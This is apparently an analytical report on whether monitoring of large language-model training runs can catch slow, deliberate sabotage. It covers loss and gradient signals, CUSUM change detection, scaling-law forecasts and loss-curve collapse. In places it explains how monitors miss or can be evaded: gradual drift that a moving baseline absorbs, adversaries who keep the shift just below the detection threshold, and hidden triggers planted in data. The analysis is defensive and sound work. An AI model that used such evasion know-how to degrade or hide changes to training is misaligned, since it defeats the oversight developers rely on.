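# Whether training-health monitoring can detect slow, deliberate degradation of an AI training run

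## What training monitors measure and what slow sabotage means

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, in hundreds of thousands of small steps over weeks or months, usually on thousands of processors. Engineers follow the run through a few summary figures: the model's average prediction error, the size of each correction, statistics of the values inside the network, and benchmark scores. This practice, called training-health monitoring, is meant to catch bugs, bad data, poor settings and failing hardware. It is an open question whether it would also expose someone deliberately making the model worse a little at a time, and how long the team would take to suspect a person. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a frontier-scale run. The evidence is indirect and comes from detection statistics, comparisons between healthy runs, faults that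 researchers injected, production incidents and a few known sabotage cases.

Whether monitoring can detect slow sabotage also matters for deterrence between states. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates its central claim that capable nations would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. The proposal covers everything from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical damage. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument but lists more conspicuous methods first, including cyberattacks on data centres and even strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.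 A strike works regardless of what training monitors detect, but covert degradation slows a rival only while the rival misses the damage, or mistakes it for ordinary engineering problems and carries on training. The covert option therefore rests on the empirical assumption that monitoring won't expose the sabotage.

### One training step

*K2-Horizon* (2026) is a convenient example because the K2 Team, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released training logs along with its six language models. The largest model has 375 billion weights. Its pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 450,000 steps in two phases.

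Each step starts with a batch, here about 33.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For every position in the text the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software scores the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. The training loss is the average over the N tokens of the batch:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

Over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase, the loss averaged 0.88 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% (e^−0.88) on the correct token.

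The software then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These sensitivities form the gradient, g, which determines the correction. The gradient's norm, ‖g‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities and measures the correction's overall size. If the norm exceeds a set limit c, gradient clipping multiplies the whole gradient by c/‖g‖ to bring its norm down to c. K2-Horizon set c at 1.0 and clipped the gradient on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, so nearly all corrections went through at full size. Clipping limits the harm from a single unusually large correction but not from a long series of ordinary-sized ones.

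Finally, the optimizer, AdamW, updates the weights. It keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, uses both to set a step for each weight, and scales that step by the learning rate. It also shrinks the weights slightly. On a large cluster, each group of processors handles its own share of the batch, and the system combines their gradients before the update, so one machine's contribution is a single term in a large sum. About every 250 steps, the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the training state from which the run can resume.

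### The signals and what they average away

Training loss is an average over the 33.6 million predictions in a batch. Averaging reduces noise but hides which predictions got worse. If a kind of text that makes up 1% of the batch became harder to predict by half a nat, the loss would rise by only 0.005. The loss also depends on the data. When the K2 Team changed the data mixture between phases, the loss rose from 0.88 at the end of the first phase to an average of 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second, which ended at 0.98. The team rightly treats the two levels as not comparable. Anyone who judges a run by its loss therefore has to know what data it was trained on and when that data changed.

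Validation loss, the same calculation on text that the model never trains on, removes part of that difficulty. Since this held-out text stays the same, a change in the curve reflects the model and not the latest batch. For *Manacá-1B* (2026), a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, the developers computed validation loss every 1,000 steps, and it fell to 2.07 nats while the noisier per-step training loss reached 2.48. But held-out text usually comes from the same corpus as the training data, so a defect throughout the corpus would appear in both.

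The gradient norm measures the size of a correction but not its direction, so two corrections with the same norm can take the model in quite different directions, one of them useless. The norm also has no fixed healthy level. In Manacá-1B, it stayed near 0.10 for most of the run and jumped as high as 24.5, but each jump passed within a step or two without lasting harm. In *K2-V2* (2025), the predecessor of K2-Horizon, the norm of a successful run drifted upward until halfway through training and then declined. Slow drift by itself is therefore not evidence of slow sabotage, because it also occurs in good runs.

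Sources disagree about how much warning the gradient norm gives of sudden training problems. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on a family of open models, describes an earlier run in which dramatic jumps in the norm often preceded jumps in the loss, and spikes became more frequent as the norm slowly grew. The K2 Team tested statistically whether the norm predicts spikes, controlling for recent spikes and restarts. Each standard deviation increase in the norm over the preceding ten steps was associated with 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of a spike, while the norm 11 to 100 steps before added no measurable predictive value. The team suspects that the ten-step rise is the start of the spike itself. Its test is the stronger evidence, though it comes from one model, and neither source looked for harm that never leads to a spike.

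Activation statistics summarize the values that pass through a layer of the network, such as their mean, variance or maximum. Collecting them can take substantial extra computation or engineering work. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens against each other. The largest attention score is an obvious statistic to monitor, but FlashAttention, the usual fast implementation, never stores the full table of scores, so recording the maximum requires changing the low-level code or repeating the calculation.

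They watched changes in the weights instead, and the result shows that the usual signals can lag by thousands of steps. In a model with 8 billion weights, they lowered the numerical precision of one part of the attention calculation, at three severities. In the worst case, the weight changes had collapsed into far fewer independent directions by step 15,000, and a statistic that measures this was at 51% of its value in a clean run. The weights themselves still looked almost normal (96% on the same statistic), and so did the size of the changes (104%). Loss and gradient norm were still falling, and accuracy on a benchmark was still improving. The loss turned upward only near step 19,000. At the mildest severity they mark no upturn, although a related statistic was 9.9% off by step 35,000.

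They acknowledge that healthy weight changes can also concentrate in a few directions, so the measurement is informative only when compared with a clean run of the same model, which a production team rarely has. *Summer-22B* (2026), on a video model, uses a theoretical reference instead. Its developers record the sizes of gradients, weights and updates for every layer and compare them with the range predicted by a mathematical theory of network scaling, with known exceptions for some kinds of parameter. Both methods need an independent reference for what a correct run should produce.

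Loss-spike alarms are automatic rules on top of these signals. The one on K2-Horizon's largest model ran every 30 minutes and looked at the loss alone. It rewound the run if ten consecutive steps all exceeded 0.97 and the highest exceeded 1.2, and a looser version, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, only notified the engineers. From a level of 0.88, then, the loss would have to rise by 0.07 before even the looser rule could respond to a gradual climb. For counting spikes afterwards the K2 Team used a score that adapts to the run:

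z = (current loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × rolling median absolute deviation)

The window covers the most recent 1% of training, the deviation measures typical scatter around the rolling median, and z above 5 counts as a spike. A rule like this detects jumps well but barely responds to drift. If the loss climbs in a straight line, the rolling median trails it by half a window. The numerator therefore stops growing once the window has filled, while the denominator increases because the scatter now includes the same lag. The average score settles below 0.7, however steep the climb. The loss in a slowly degraded run can also keep falling, just more slowly than it should.

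Periodic evaluations measure what people care about most directly, because they test saved checkpoints on actual tasks. But they are infrequent, and their scores can fluctuate sharply. At one mid-training checkpoint of K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model, scores on MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics) dropped by about 28 and 15 percentage points, respectively, with no spike in the loss. Both had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. As far as anyone knows, sabotage did not cause the drop, so a sabotage alarm would have been false. Averaging scores over questions also hides uneven damage, and a skill that no benchmark covers can decline unnoticed.

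*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a dashboard that logs two groups of figures every 500 steps. The first covers loss, gradient norm, invalid numbers and hardware utilisation. The second covers capability checks, including 200 held-out programming problems and prediction error on general text. The dashboard takes no action automatically, so developers read it and decide whether to pause and inspect the data. In *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026), who build a competing kind of monitor, call the usual signals coarse, noisy and of little help with many training errors. They have an interest in promoting their own tool, but the examples above mostly support their criticism.

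### Slow degradation and other harms

Slow degradation is a lasting loss of model quality that builds up from effects too small to stand out at any one step. A convenient measure is the compute-equivalent loss, which is the share of the run's compute that a healthy run would not have needed to reach the same final loss. If a healthy run would have needed only 90% of the compute, the compute-equivalent loss is 10%. For K2-Horizon's largest model, which was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, that would mean wasting the compute used to train on about 1.5 trillion tokens.

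The same damage can look tiny when measured in nats. Over the last 190,000 of the second phase's 240,000 steps, that model's loss fell by 0.03 nats, from 1.01 to 0.98. Those steps made up more than two-fifths of all pre-training steps.

A smooth loss curve doesn't prove that a training run is healthy either. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that, for a family of chemistry models, a much lower learning rate prevented loss spikes but slowed learning and led to a higher final loss. An overly cautious setting like this produces a smooth curve but a worse model, even when no one intends harm.

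A crash is much easier to detect than slow degradation, because the job stops. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that failures with clear error messages take around 60 seconds to detect. A loss of speed wastes time and money, but each completed step still trains the model as intended, and utilisation figures show the slowdown even when its cause is unclear. Slow degradation can harm the model while the job keeps running at full speed. The categories in ByteDance's table of incidents, drawn from 778,135 training jobs over three months, include hangs, drops in utilisation and invalid numbers, but none covers a model that trains at full speed and comes out worse than it should.

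Someone can also plant a hidden behaviour, which appears only in response to a particular trigger, in a model that otherwise stays capable. There may then be no general loss of quality to find, so average signals are poorly suited to detecting it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted many separate experiments into the training data of a one-billion-weight model, and the model's loss and gradient norm stayed close to those of the ordinary version. The insertions were research, not attacks, but they show that extensive deliberate changes to the data can have little effect on these two measures.

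Interference that lowers general quality could enter a run through the data, the code and settings, the computation, or the saved checkpoints. The data passes through web publishers, suppliers, annotators and filtering pipelines before the training team sees it. The team's own engineers can change the code and settings, as can, less directly, whoever maintains the software they depend on. Cluster operators and hardware makers control the computation. Anyone with sufficient rights over the storage could alter the checkpoints, which the K2 Team copies to a commercial cloud service as well as keeping on the cluster. An outsider with stolen credentials would have the same access as their owner. Legitimate changes and accidental damage are also common in all four places. ByteDance counted 9,582 manual restarts to adjust code or data in the same three months.

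### Detection, diagnosis and attribution

Whether monitoring works against slow sabotage involves three separate questions, and a team can succeed at one and fail at the next. The first is detection, meaning whether monitoring raises a justified alarm and how long after the fault began. Delay matters because the remedy for a bad stretch is to go back to a good checkpoint. The deepest rewind in the pre-training of K2-Horizon's largest model was 4,217 steps. If harm had begun 100,000 steps before the alarm, a rewind of that depth would have restored an already damaged model.

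Engineers often restore a run without a diagnosis, meaning without finding the technical cause. Near step 200,520 of the first phase, the K2 Team resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times as spikes kept returning, and got past the trouble by rewinding further, which did not require knowing why the spikes occurred. Wan and colleagues explain that causes are hard to identify because invalid loss values can come from bad data, a bug, or silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without an error. The origin is even harder to trace once the system has combined gradients from all machines. ByteDance's software therefore prioritises isolating faults quickly over finding their exact cause. If a restart cures the problem, the software treats the fault as transient. Across 19 very large jobs, such retries resolved 22.7% of failures.

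Attribution means determining whether a person or group caused the fault on purpose, and if so, who. A wrong value in a settings file has the same effect on the loss whether somebody mistyped it or chose it, so evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as access records, the history of code changes, or a pattern across incidents. Ordinary fault-handling does not include a search for this evidence. When Wan and colleagues sorted 92 incidents from one month of large jobs by root cause, they used two categories, infrastructure and user code. Their design explicitly allows for human error, but none of its checks (retry, undo recent code, hunt for a faulty machine) tests whether the error was deliberate. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) uses the phrase "quietly sabotages your training" to describe an accidental bug in how its software divided a model among processors.

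## How small a lasting loss of quality statistics can reveal

A team has to detect slow degradation before it can diagnose or attribute it, and detecting it means deciding whether a noisy curve has moved. Statisticians have worked on that problem since the 1950s, originally for quality control in manufacturing. By combining measurements from many steps, their methods can detect a lasting rise in loss far smaller than the noise at any single step. But these methods assume that the team knows what loss a healthy run would have shown, and working that out is most of the difficulty.

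### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose engineers know the expected loss of a healthy run at every step, and actual losses scatter around it with standard deviation σ. Suppose a fault then raises the loss by a constant amount δ, much smaller than σ. The increase is too small to notice at any single step, but averaging over many steps reduces the noise and leaves the increase unchanged.

The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, exploits this difference. It keeps a running score S and updates it with each new observation x:

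S(new) = max(0, S(old) + ln[p₁(x) / p₀(x)])

Here p₀(x) is the probability density of x in a healthy run and p₁(x) its density after the fault. An observation that fits the fault better raises the score, and one that fits a healthy run better lowers it. The floor at zero prevents a long healthy stretch from building up a credit that a later fault would first have to use up. When S passes a threshold, the alarm goes off. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, the amount added at each step is

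(δ/σ²) × (x − expected loss − δ/2)

so a loss counts as evidence of the fault only if it exceeds the expected value by more than half the shift.

A low threshold gives quick alarms and many false ones. To compare detectors fairly, statisticians fix the average time between false alarms in a healthy run, γ, and then look for the shortest detection delay. Gary Lorden of Caltech settled the question in 1971 for the worst case, in which the change comes at the least convenient moment. Much of his early work on such problems grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. For large γ, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

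delay ≈ ln γ / D

where D is the average evidence per observation after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a shift δ in Gaussian noise, D = δ²/2σ². *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) puts the intuition simply: a detector has to collect ln γ units of evidence before it stops, and each observation supplies D of them. CUSUM reaches this limit. Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) notes.

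The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so if γ is 100,000 steps, making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay by only a fifth. A team could watch 1,000 statistics at once and keep the same total rate of false alarms by allowing each statistic a thousandth of that rate, which would lengthen the delay by about 60%. The size of the fault affects the delay much more, since halving δ quadruples it.

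### An illustrative run

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.02 nats and is independent from step to step, and the team accepts one false alarm per 100,000 steps for each signal. A run as long as K2-Horizon's, with 450,000 steps, would then produce four or five false alarms per signal.

A constant shift of 0.01 nats is half the standard deviation of the noise. It provides D = 0.01²/(2 × 0.02²) = 0.125 units of evidence per step. Detection requires ln(100,000), or about 11.5 units, so it takes about 92 steps. A shift of 0.001 nats provides a hundredth as much evidence per step, so detecting it takes about 9,200 steps, or 2% of such a run.

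Lorden's formula overestimates the delay for weak shifts, because when evidence arrives in very small amounts, a threshold below ln γ already keeps false alarms rare enough. A finer approximation gives delays of about 67 and 3,100 steps. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that approximations of this type become exact, under certain conditions, as the shift shrinks. They also show that Lorden's formula fails against an adversary who knows the false-alarm limit and chooses a smaller shift when the limit is stricter, because the delay can then grow in proportion to γ rather than ln γ. But such an adversary gives up most of the harm they could do. Even by Lorden's formula, any constant shift above about 0.0003 nats would be detected within 100,000 steps.

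A drift is harder to detect at first and easier later. If the excess grows by r = 0.000001 nats per step, the evidence per step grows with the square of the elapsed time, and the total after T steps is r²T³/(6σ²). This total reaches 11.5 after about 3,000 steps, when the excess is 0.003 nats, roughly a seventh of the noise. The calculation assumes a detector tuned to the right slope. A real detector would be somewhat slower because it would have to cover many possible slopes.

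The team may not know the healthy curve exactly. If its expected loss could be wrong by 0.01 nats in either direction, averaging over more steps doesn't reduce that error, because it is the same at every step. Averaging 10,000 independent steps reduces only the random error, to 0.0002 nats. The drift then stays within the uncertainty in the expected loss for 10,000 steps, and a constant excess of 0.005 nats can stay within it for the whole run. If that excess appeared suddenly, it would still stand out against the steps just before it, but if it was there from the first step or grew gradually, there would be no clearly unaffected steps just before it to compare against.

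An uncertainty of 0.01 nats is not an extreme assumption. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found average gaps of 0.011 and 0.016 nats between small healthy runs that differed only in random starting weights or data order. They also say that no universal threshold marks a meaningful difference between two loss curves.

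### What a small excess costs in compute

Scaling laws provide an estimate of how much compute an excess of 0.01 nats represents. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many runs, that relates final loss L to training compute C:

L = E + K × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, a floor that no amount of compute can remove. The rest, R = L − E, is the reducible loss, and α sets how quickly compute reduces it. Inverting the formula shows that the compute needed is proportional to R^(−1/α). If sabotage leaves a run ΔL above the loss it should have reached, then

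wasted share = 1 − (R / (R + ΔL))^(1/α)

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured this compute-equivalent loss for models with 34 to 344 million weights, trained on text in which repeated documents took up a tenth of the training budget. In the worst cases, held-out loss rose by only 2% to 4%, but the runs wasted 19% to 33% of their compute.

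If a larger run has R = 0.2 nats and α between 0.15 and 0.18, an excess of 0.01 nats wastes 24% to 28% of the compute. An error of that size in the reference could therefore hide serious damage. The table compares the detection delay from the illustrative run with the compute wasted at three values of R. Each range covers both values of α.

| Lasting excess (nats) | Steps to detect if the healthy curve is known | Waste at R = 0.4 | Waste at R = 0.2 | Waste at R = 0.1 |
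|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,200 | 1–2% | 3% | 5–6% |
| 0.003 | 1,000 | 4–5% | 8–9% | 15–18% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 13–15% | 24–28% | 41–47% |

The exponents come from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which modelled loss as a floor of 1.69 nats plus one term that shrinks with model size and another that shrinks with the amount of data. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) calculates that the two terms imply an α of about 0.154 when model and data grow together in the best proportion. It also warns that fitting a power law to the total loss, including the floor, gives an exponent of about 0.05. That exponent describes a different quantity, and using it in the formula above would greatly exaggerate the answer.

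The upper value, about 0.18, follows from a refit of the Chinchilla data by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They concluded that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the published confidence intervals were implausibly narrow, since intervals that tight would have required more than 600,000 experiments and DeepMind probably ran fewer than 500. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring, but mainly about Chinchilla's advice on how much data to use for a model of a given size. The exponent can also differ considerably between model families. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted 0.317 to their small models, and with that value the same 0.01 nats would be equivalent to losing about 14% of the compute.

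The reducible loss is even harder to estimate, because nobody observes the floor directly and it has to be extrapolated from a curve to infinite compute. A team also can't use the floor from another study, because it depends on the text and how the text is divided into tokens. Both differ between K2-Horizon and Chinchilla, which is why K2-Horizon's final pre-training loss of 0.98 nats can be well below Chinchilla's estimated floor. Because Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted their three-parameter law to six runs, they treat the resulting percentages as point estimates.

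The conversion from loss to compute is also only a rough guide. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that with enough compute, the loss comes so close to the floor that all training configurations become about equally effective. In that range, the formula would give an enormous figure for wasted compute even when the difference in loss hardly affects the model. The shape of the law is an assumption too, and several alternatives have been published. A figure like "a quarter of the compute" is good enough to show that hundredths of a nat matter, but not to estimate the compute wasted in a particular incident.

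### How real training noise departs from the model

The worked example assumed independent noise of constant size, but training loss may not behave that way. An unhelpful update stays in the weights, so part of its effect carries into the next few steps, and neighbouring batches may contain similar text. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that 90% of each step's deviation carries over to the next. A shift then takes 19 times as long to detect, and the delays of 92 and 9,200 steps become about 1,750 and 175,000. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that Lorden's formula still holds for dependent data if the average evidence per observation settles to a constant, but the team has to estimate that constant from real runs. A detector designed for independent noise will count the same chance deviation many times and raise false alarms far more often than planned.

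The size of the noise can change too. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) measured gradient noise in three OLMo2 models after randomly shifting their weights, and found that it increased with distance from the starting point. Random shifts may not reflect actual training, so the result is only suggestive. If real runs behave similarly, a gradient-norm alarm calibrated in the first weeks would be wrong later, even without sabotage.

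Teams also change the expected curve on purpose. A change of data mixture moved K2-Horizon's loss by about twenty times the excess loss that corresponds to wasting a quarter of the compute in the example above. After such a change, the team needs a new reference for the new data.

Liu and colleagues show that the loss depends mostly on the learning rate divided by the overall size of the weights, a ratio they call the effective learning rate. Removing weight decay, the routine shrinking of the weights at each step, changed this ratio and moved the loss curve substantially. When they adjusted the learning rate to restore the ratio, the curve returned to within 0.005 nats of the original on average. A monitor that tracks the planned learning rate but not the size of the weights would therefore predict the wrong loss.

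The same experiments explain why a higher loss partway through a run does not always last. A run that controls the size of its weights can start with a higher loss than a run that doesn't, and later reach a lower one. A team that stopped every run with excess loss early on would therefore stop some good ones. This is a problem for monitoring slow degradation, because the excess that matters is at the end of the run, when it is too late to save the compute.

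The scatter within a single run doesn't show what its level should be, either. *Signal and Noise* (2025), on benchmark evaluation, separates the variation between runs with different random seeds or data orders from the variation between neighbouring checkpoints of one run. Because repeating a large run is too expensive, it proposes measuring the noise of the last few checkpoints as a substitute. That is sensible for judging whether a benchmark is reliable, but it can miss sabotage, because a run whose every checkpoint is slightly worse than it should be can have ordinary scatter. Testing on more text doesn't solve this. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a small model with five seeds and found that very little of the spread in validation loss was due to the limited size of the test set.

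### Baselines that absorb the damage

Without a forecast, a monitor can instead keep updating its baseline from recent history. This allows for planned changes and slow healthy trends, but slow damage also gradually becomes part of the baseline.

A rolling median, like the one in K2-Horizon's spike score, trails a steady climb by half its window. With a window of 4,500 steps, a monitor would put the excess from the illustrative drift at about 0.002 nats even after 100,000 steps, when the true excess has reached 0.1 nats. CUSUM alone doesn't fix this if its expected loss comes from a moving baseline, because it then adds up only the differences that remain after subtracting that baseline.

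Security researchers call this the boiling frog problem, after the story of a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, demonstrated it with traffic data from Abilene, an American research network. Their detector learned the main patterns of a week's traffic and flagged later traffic that did not fit them. When trained on clean data, it missed 4% of attacks. After three weeks of gradually increasing interference with its training data, it missed about 50%. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* adds that the gradual version needed much less interference in total and only moderately more time. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared several speeds and similarly found that slower changes took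 many more weeks but attracted less notice.

AI training closely parallels the network studies, with two differences. The network attackers deliberately targeted the detector's training data, while someone degrading an AI run would not have to think about the monitor, because a moving baseline adjusts to the worsening loss. But a training team has more independent knowledge to draw on than Abilene's operators had, because network traffic has no equivalent of a scaling law.

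*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested whether detectors could notice gradual corruption of the sensor readings of four simulated robots. A neural network predicted each robot's next reading, and three kinds of detector monitored the prediction errors. The detection rate rose sharply from close to 0% to close to 100% once the drift passed a threshold speed. Changing the detector's settings moved this threshold by roughly a factor of ten, but a larger and more accurate prediction network left it almost unchanged, because detection depended on the size of the drift relative to normal variation. Some drifts made the most fragile robot fall over before any detector responded.

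Hong's detectors compared errors with a fixed baseline from before the drift, so a shifting baseline cannot explain the result. A time limit probably explains part of it. Each episode ended at most 700 steps after the drift began, so a drift that would have become detectable at step 2,000 counted as a miss. Training runs end too, so the limit is not unrealistic, but the experiment doesn't show that slow drift would never be detected. The paper is also a single-author preprint on simulated robots, and its numbers do not carry over to language models.

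Re-learning does not always fail. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposed a defence for the network detector. In Nelson's longer account, contaminating one training period seriously weakened the ordinary detector but barely affected the defended one. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports that neural detectors for industrial control systems were harder to mislead in this way even when they kept learning. The most useful result for a training team is probably the theoretical one in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). An attacker could shift the baseline effectively without external constraints, but suitable constraints put a strict upper bound on the attacker's gain. The counterpart for a training run would be a baseline that can follow recent losses only within limits set independently of the run.

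### Must serious damage show up somewhere?

The best argument for monitoring is that a saboteur can't slow a rival effectively and stay hidden. To slow the rival, the saboteur has to make the final model worse, and a model that is generally worse has a higher loss on suitable held-out text. Unlike noise, this excess loss persists for tens or hundreds of thousands of steps, and each step adds evidence of it. In the illustrative run, a constant excess of 0.0003 nats, which corresponds to about 1% of the compute at R = 0.2, can be detected within 100,000 steps.

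The arithmetic is right, and it shows that larger noise at each step is not enough to hide a small effect. But the excess is the difference between the observed loss and the loss the run would have had without the degradation. The team did not observe that second loss, and the argument assumes that someone knows it to within a few ten-thousandths of a nat.

The run's own earlier loss curve can serve as a crude baseline. The illustrative drift is about six times as fast as K2-Horizon's improvement late in pre-training, so at that stage it would make the loss rise, which engineers would find odd even without a forecast. A slower drift would only flatten the curve. Loss curves also flatten late in healthy training, so engineers could easily attribute the change to the schedule or the data.

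A forecast from smaller runs gives an expected level, but the forecast has some error and must be independent of whatever went wrong. If the small runs used the same corrupted data or faulty code, the forecast already includes part of the damage and the large run will seem to be on track. A paired run has the same weakness when the two runs share a data pipeline, and at full scale it doubles the cost. Recomputing selected steps on other hardware comes closest to an exact reference, but it checks only whether the machines calculated correctly, so it cannot detect a badly chosen setting.

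Nor does the argument cover harm to one narrow skill, which an average can hide.

The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how accurate the reference must be. At R = 0.2 nats, detecting a run that wastes 10% of its compute requires a reference with an error of at most 0.003 to 0.004 nats. If the run wastes 5%, the error must be below 0.002 nats.

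## How predictable a healthy run is

In the example above, a team could detect that a run was wasting a tenth of its compute only if it knew the correct loss to within 0.003 or 0.004 nats. That is less than half a percent of a final loss near 1 nat, like K2-Horizon's. The best published forecasts come close to this accuracy, but they are for fairly small models, often from families that their developers designed to be comparable.

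### Forecasting the final loss

OpenAI described the basic method in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its engineers trained small models with the same methodology as GPT-4, each using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a scaling law with a minimum loss term to the results. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they extrapolated the law to predict its final loss on internal code outside the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate.

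The forecast used no results from the large run, so a fault that affected only that run could not have shifted it.

*Signal and Noise* reports errors for a smaller extrapolation, from models with at most a few billion weights to the 13-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. It forecast bits per byte on benchmark answers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This is essentially a loss on a small, specialised text. For the average over 30 benchmarks, the forecast was off by 1.03% in one set of fits and 0.4% in another. If the same percentages applied to a loss of 1 nat, the errors would be 0.010 and 0.004 nats. In the earlier example, the larger error could hide a waste of about a quarter of the compute, and the smaller one about a tenth.

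### Comparing whole loss curves

A team can check a final-loss forecast only when the run is over. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a regularity that makes earlier comparisons possible: with suitable training lengths, loss curves from models of different sizes have almost the same shape. To see it, plot the loss against the fraction x of training completed instead of the step number. Then subtract the estimated floor E and divide by the value at the end of the run:

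rescaled loss = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

Every rescaled curve ends at 1, and the curves of large and small models overlap almost exactly, which the researchers call collapse.

A simple scaling law explains it. Suppose the reducible loss is T^(−a) + M^(−b), where T is the number of training tokens and M the number of weights, both in suitable units. For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest when T^(−a) = k × M^(−b), with k = b/a. A model trained for that length has a reducible loss of M^(−b) × (k + 1) at the end, and M^(−b) × (k × x^(−a) + 1) at fraction x. Dividing the second by the first gives

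rescaled loss = (k × x^(−a) + 1) / (k + 1)

The model's size cancels out. This derivation assumes a constant learning rate. A changing learning rate bends the curve, but Qiu and colleagues show that it does so in nearly the same way for models of all sizes.

The networks resembled language models but had only about 10 to 80 million weights, and they learned to predict chess moves or images converted into tokens. With a constant learning rate, the rescaled curves of different sizes differed about as much as runs that varied only in random seed. With a learning rate that fell to zero, the differences became smaller than this seed noise for up to the last half of training. This happens because a run that is slightly unlucky at 70% of training is usually still unlucky at the end, so dividing its loss curve by its own final loss removes much of that luck. Some of the agreement near the end is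 automatic, though, because every curve must end at 1.

The comparison is also sensitive to poor settings. When the researchers used one learning rate for simple networks of every size instead of adjusting it for size, the rescaled curves separated even at sizes where the final losses were nearly identical. This sensitivity helps in finding faults, but it also means an honest mistake in scaling the settings can look like a fault.

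Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the method to practical language models. The team, at the chip maker Cerebras Systems, trained a family called Celerity with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. They found that three things must match across sizes: the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per weight, and a quantity called the AdamW timescale,

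τ = B / (η × λ × D)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of training tokens. Roughly, τ is the fraction of the run over which an update continues to influence the weights. Meta's Llama 2 models differ in both τ and tokens per weight, and their curves do not collapse. Unlike Qiu's group, Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment without subtracting a floor, so their rescaled loss is simply the loss divided by its final value.

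They also fitted a formula for the rescaled curve to 112 runs of a model with 111 million weights and tested it on larger models. The average error was 1.07% at 610 million weights, 0.66% at 1.7 billion and 0.54% at 3.3 billion, where training took about 1,000 times as much compute. The last figure rests on seven runs, and the tests on larger models included fewer extreme settings, so the improvement may not be entirely due to scale. For a final loss of 1 nat, 0.54% is about 0.005 nats, more than the 0.003 to 0.004 that the earlier example requires. Some of the error comes from the formula itself. When they fitted its parameters separately to each complete 610-million-weight curve, the error was still 0.50%.

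### A fault that the comparison exposed

The strongest evidence for the method comes from a real fault. In the first attempt to train Celerity's 1.8-billion-weight model on 424 billion tokens, the training loss rose noticeably only after 90% of the run, and even that rise was easier to see after smoothing. When Bergsma and colleagues compared the run's loss curve with the rescaled curve of the 500-million-weight model, they found that the two had begun to separate near 60%.

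Knowing that the separation began at 60% made the diagnosis possible, because the job had restarted on a new allocation of machines at that point. The late rise alone would have suggested repeated data near the end of training. The team ran short tests with different batch sizes, measured which ones departed from the reference, and traced the problem to a numerical error in the loss calculation that occurred only at certain batch sizes. After they fixed the code and restarted from a point before the separation, the run followed the reference closely.

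About 127 billion tokens passed between the start of the fault and the visible rise in loss. But the paper does not describe an alarm at 60%, and the team seems to have located the start in hindsight. A monitor that made the same comparison automatically could have warned much earlier, though how much earlier depends on its threshold. Bergsma and colleagues recommend such a monitor and let each team choose the threshold.

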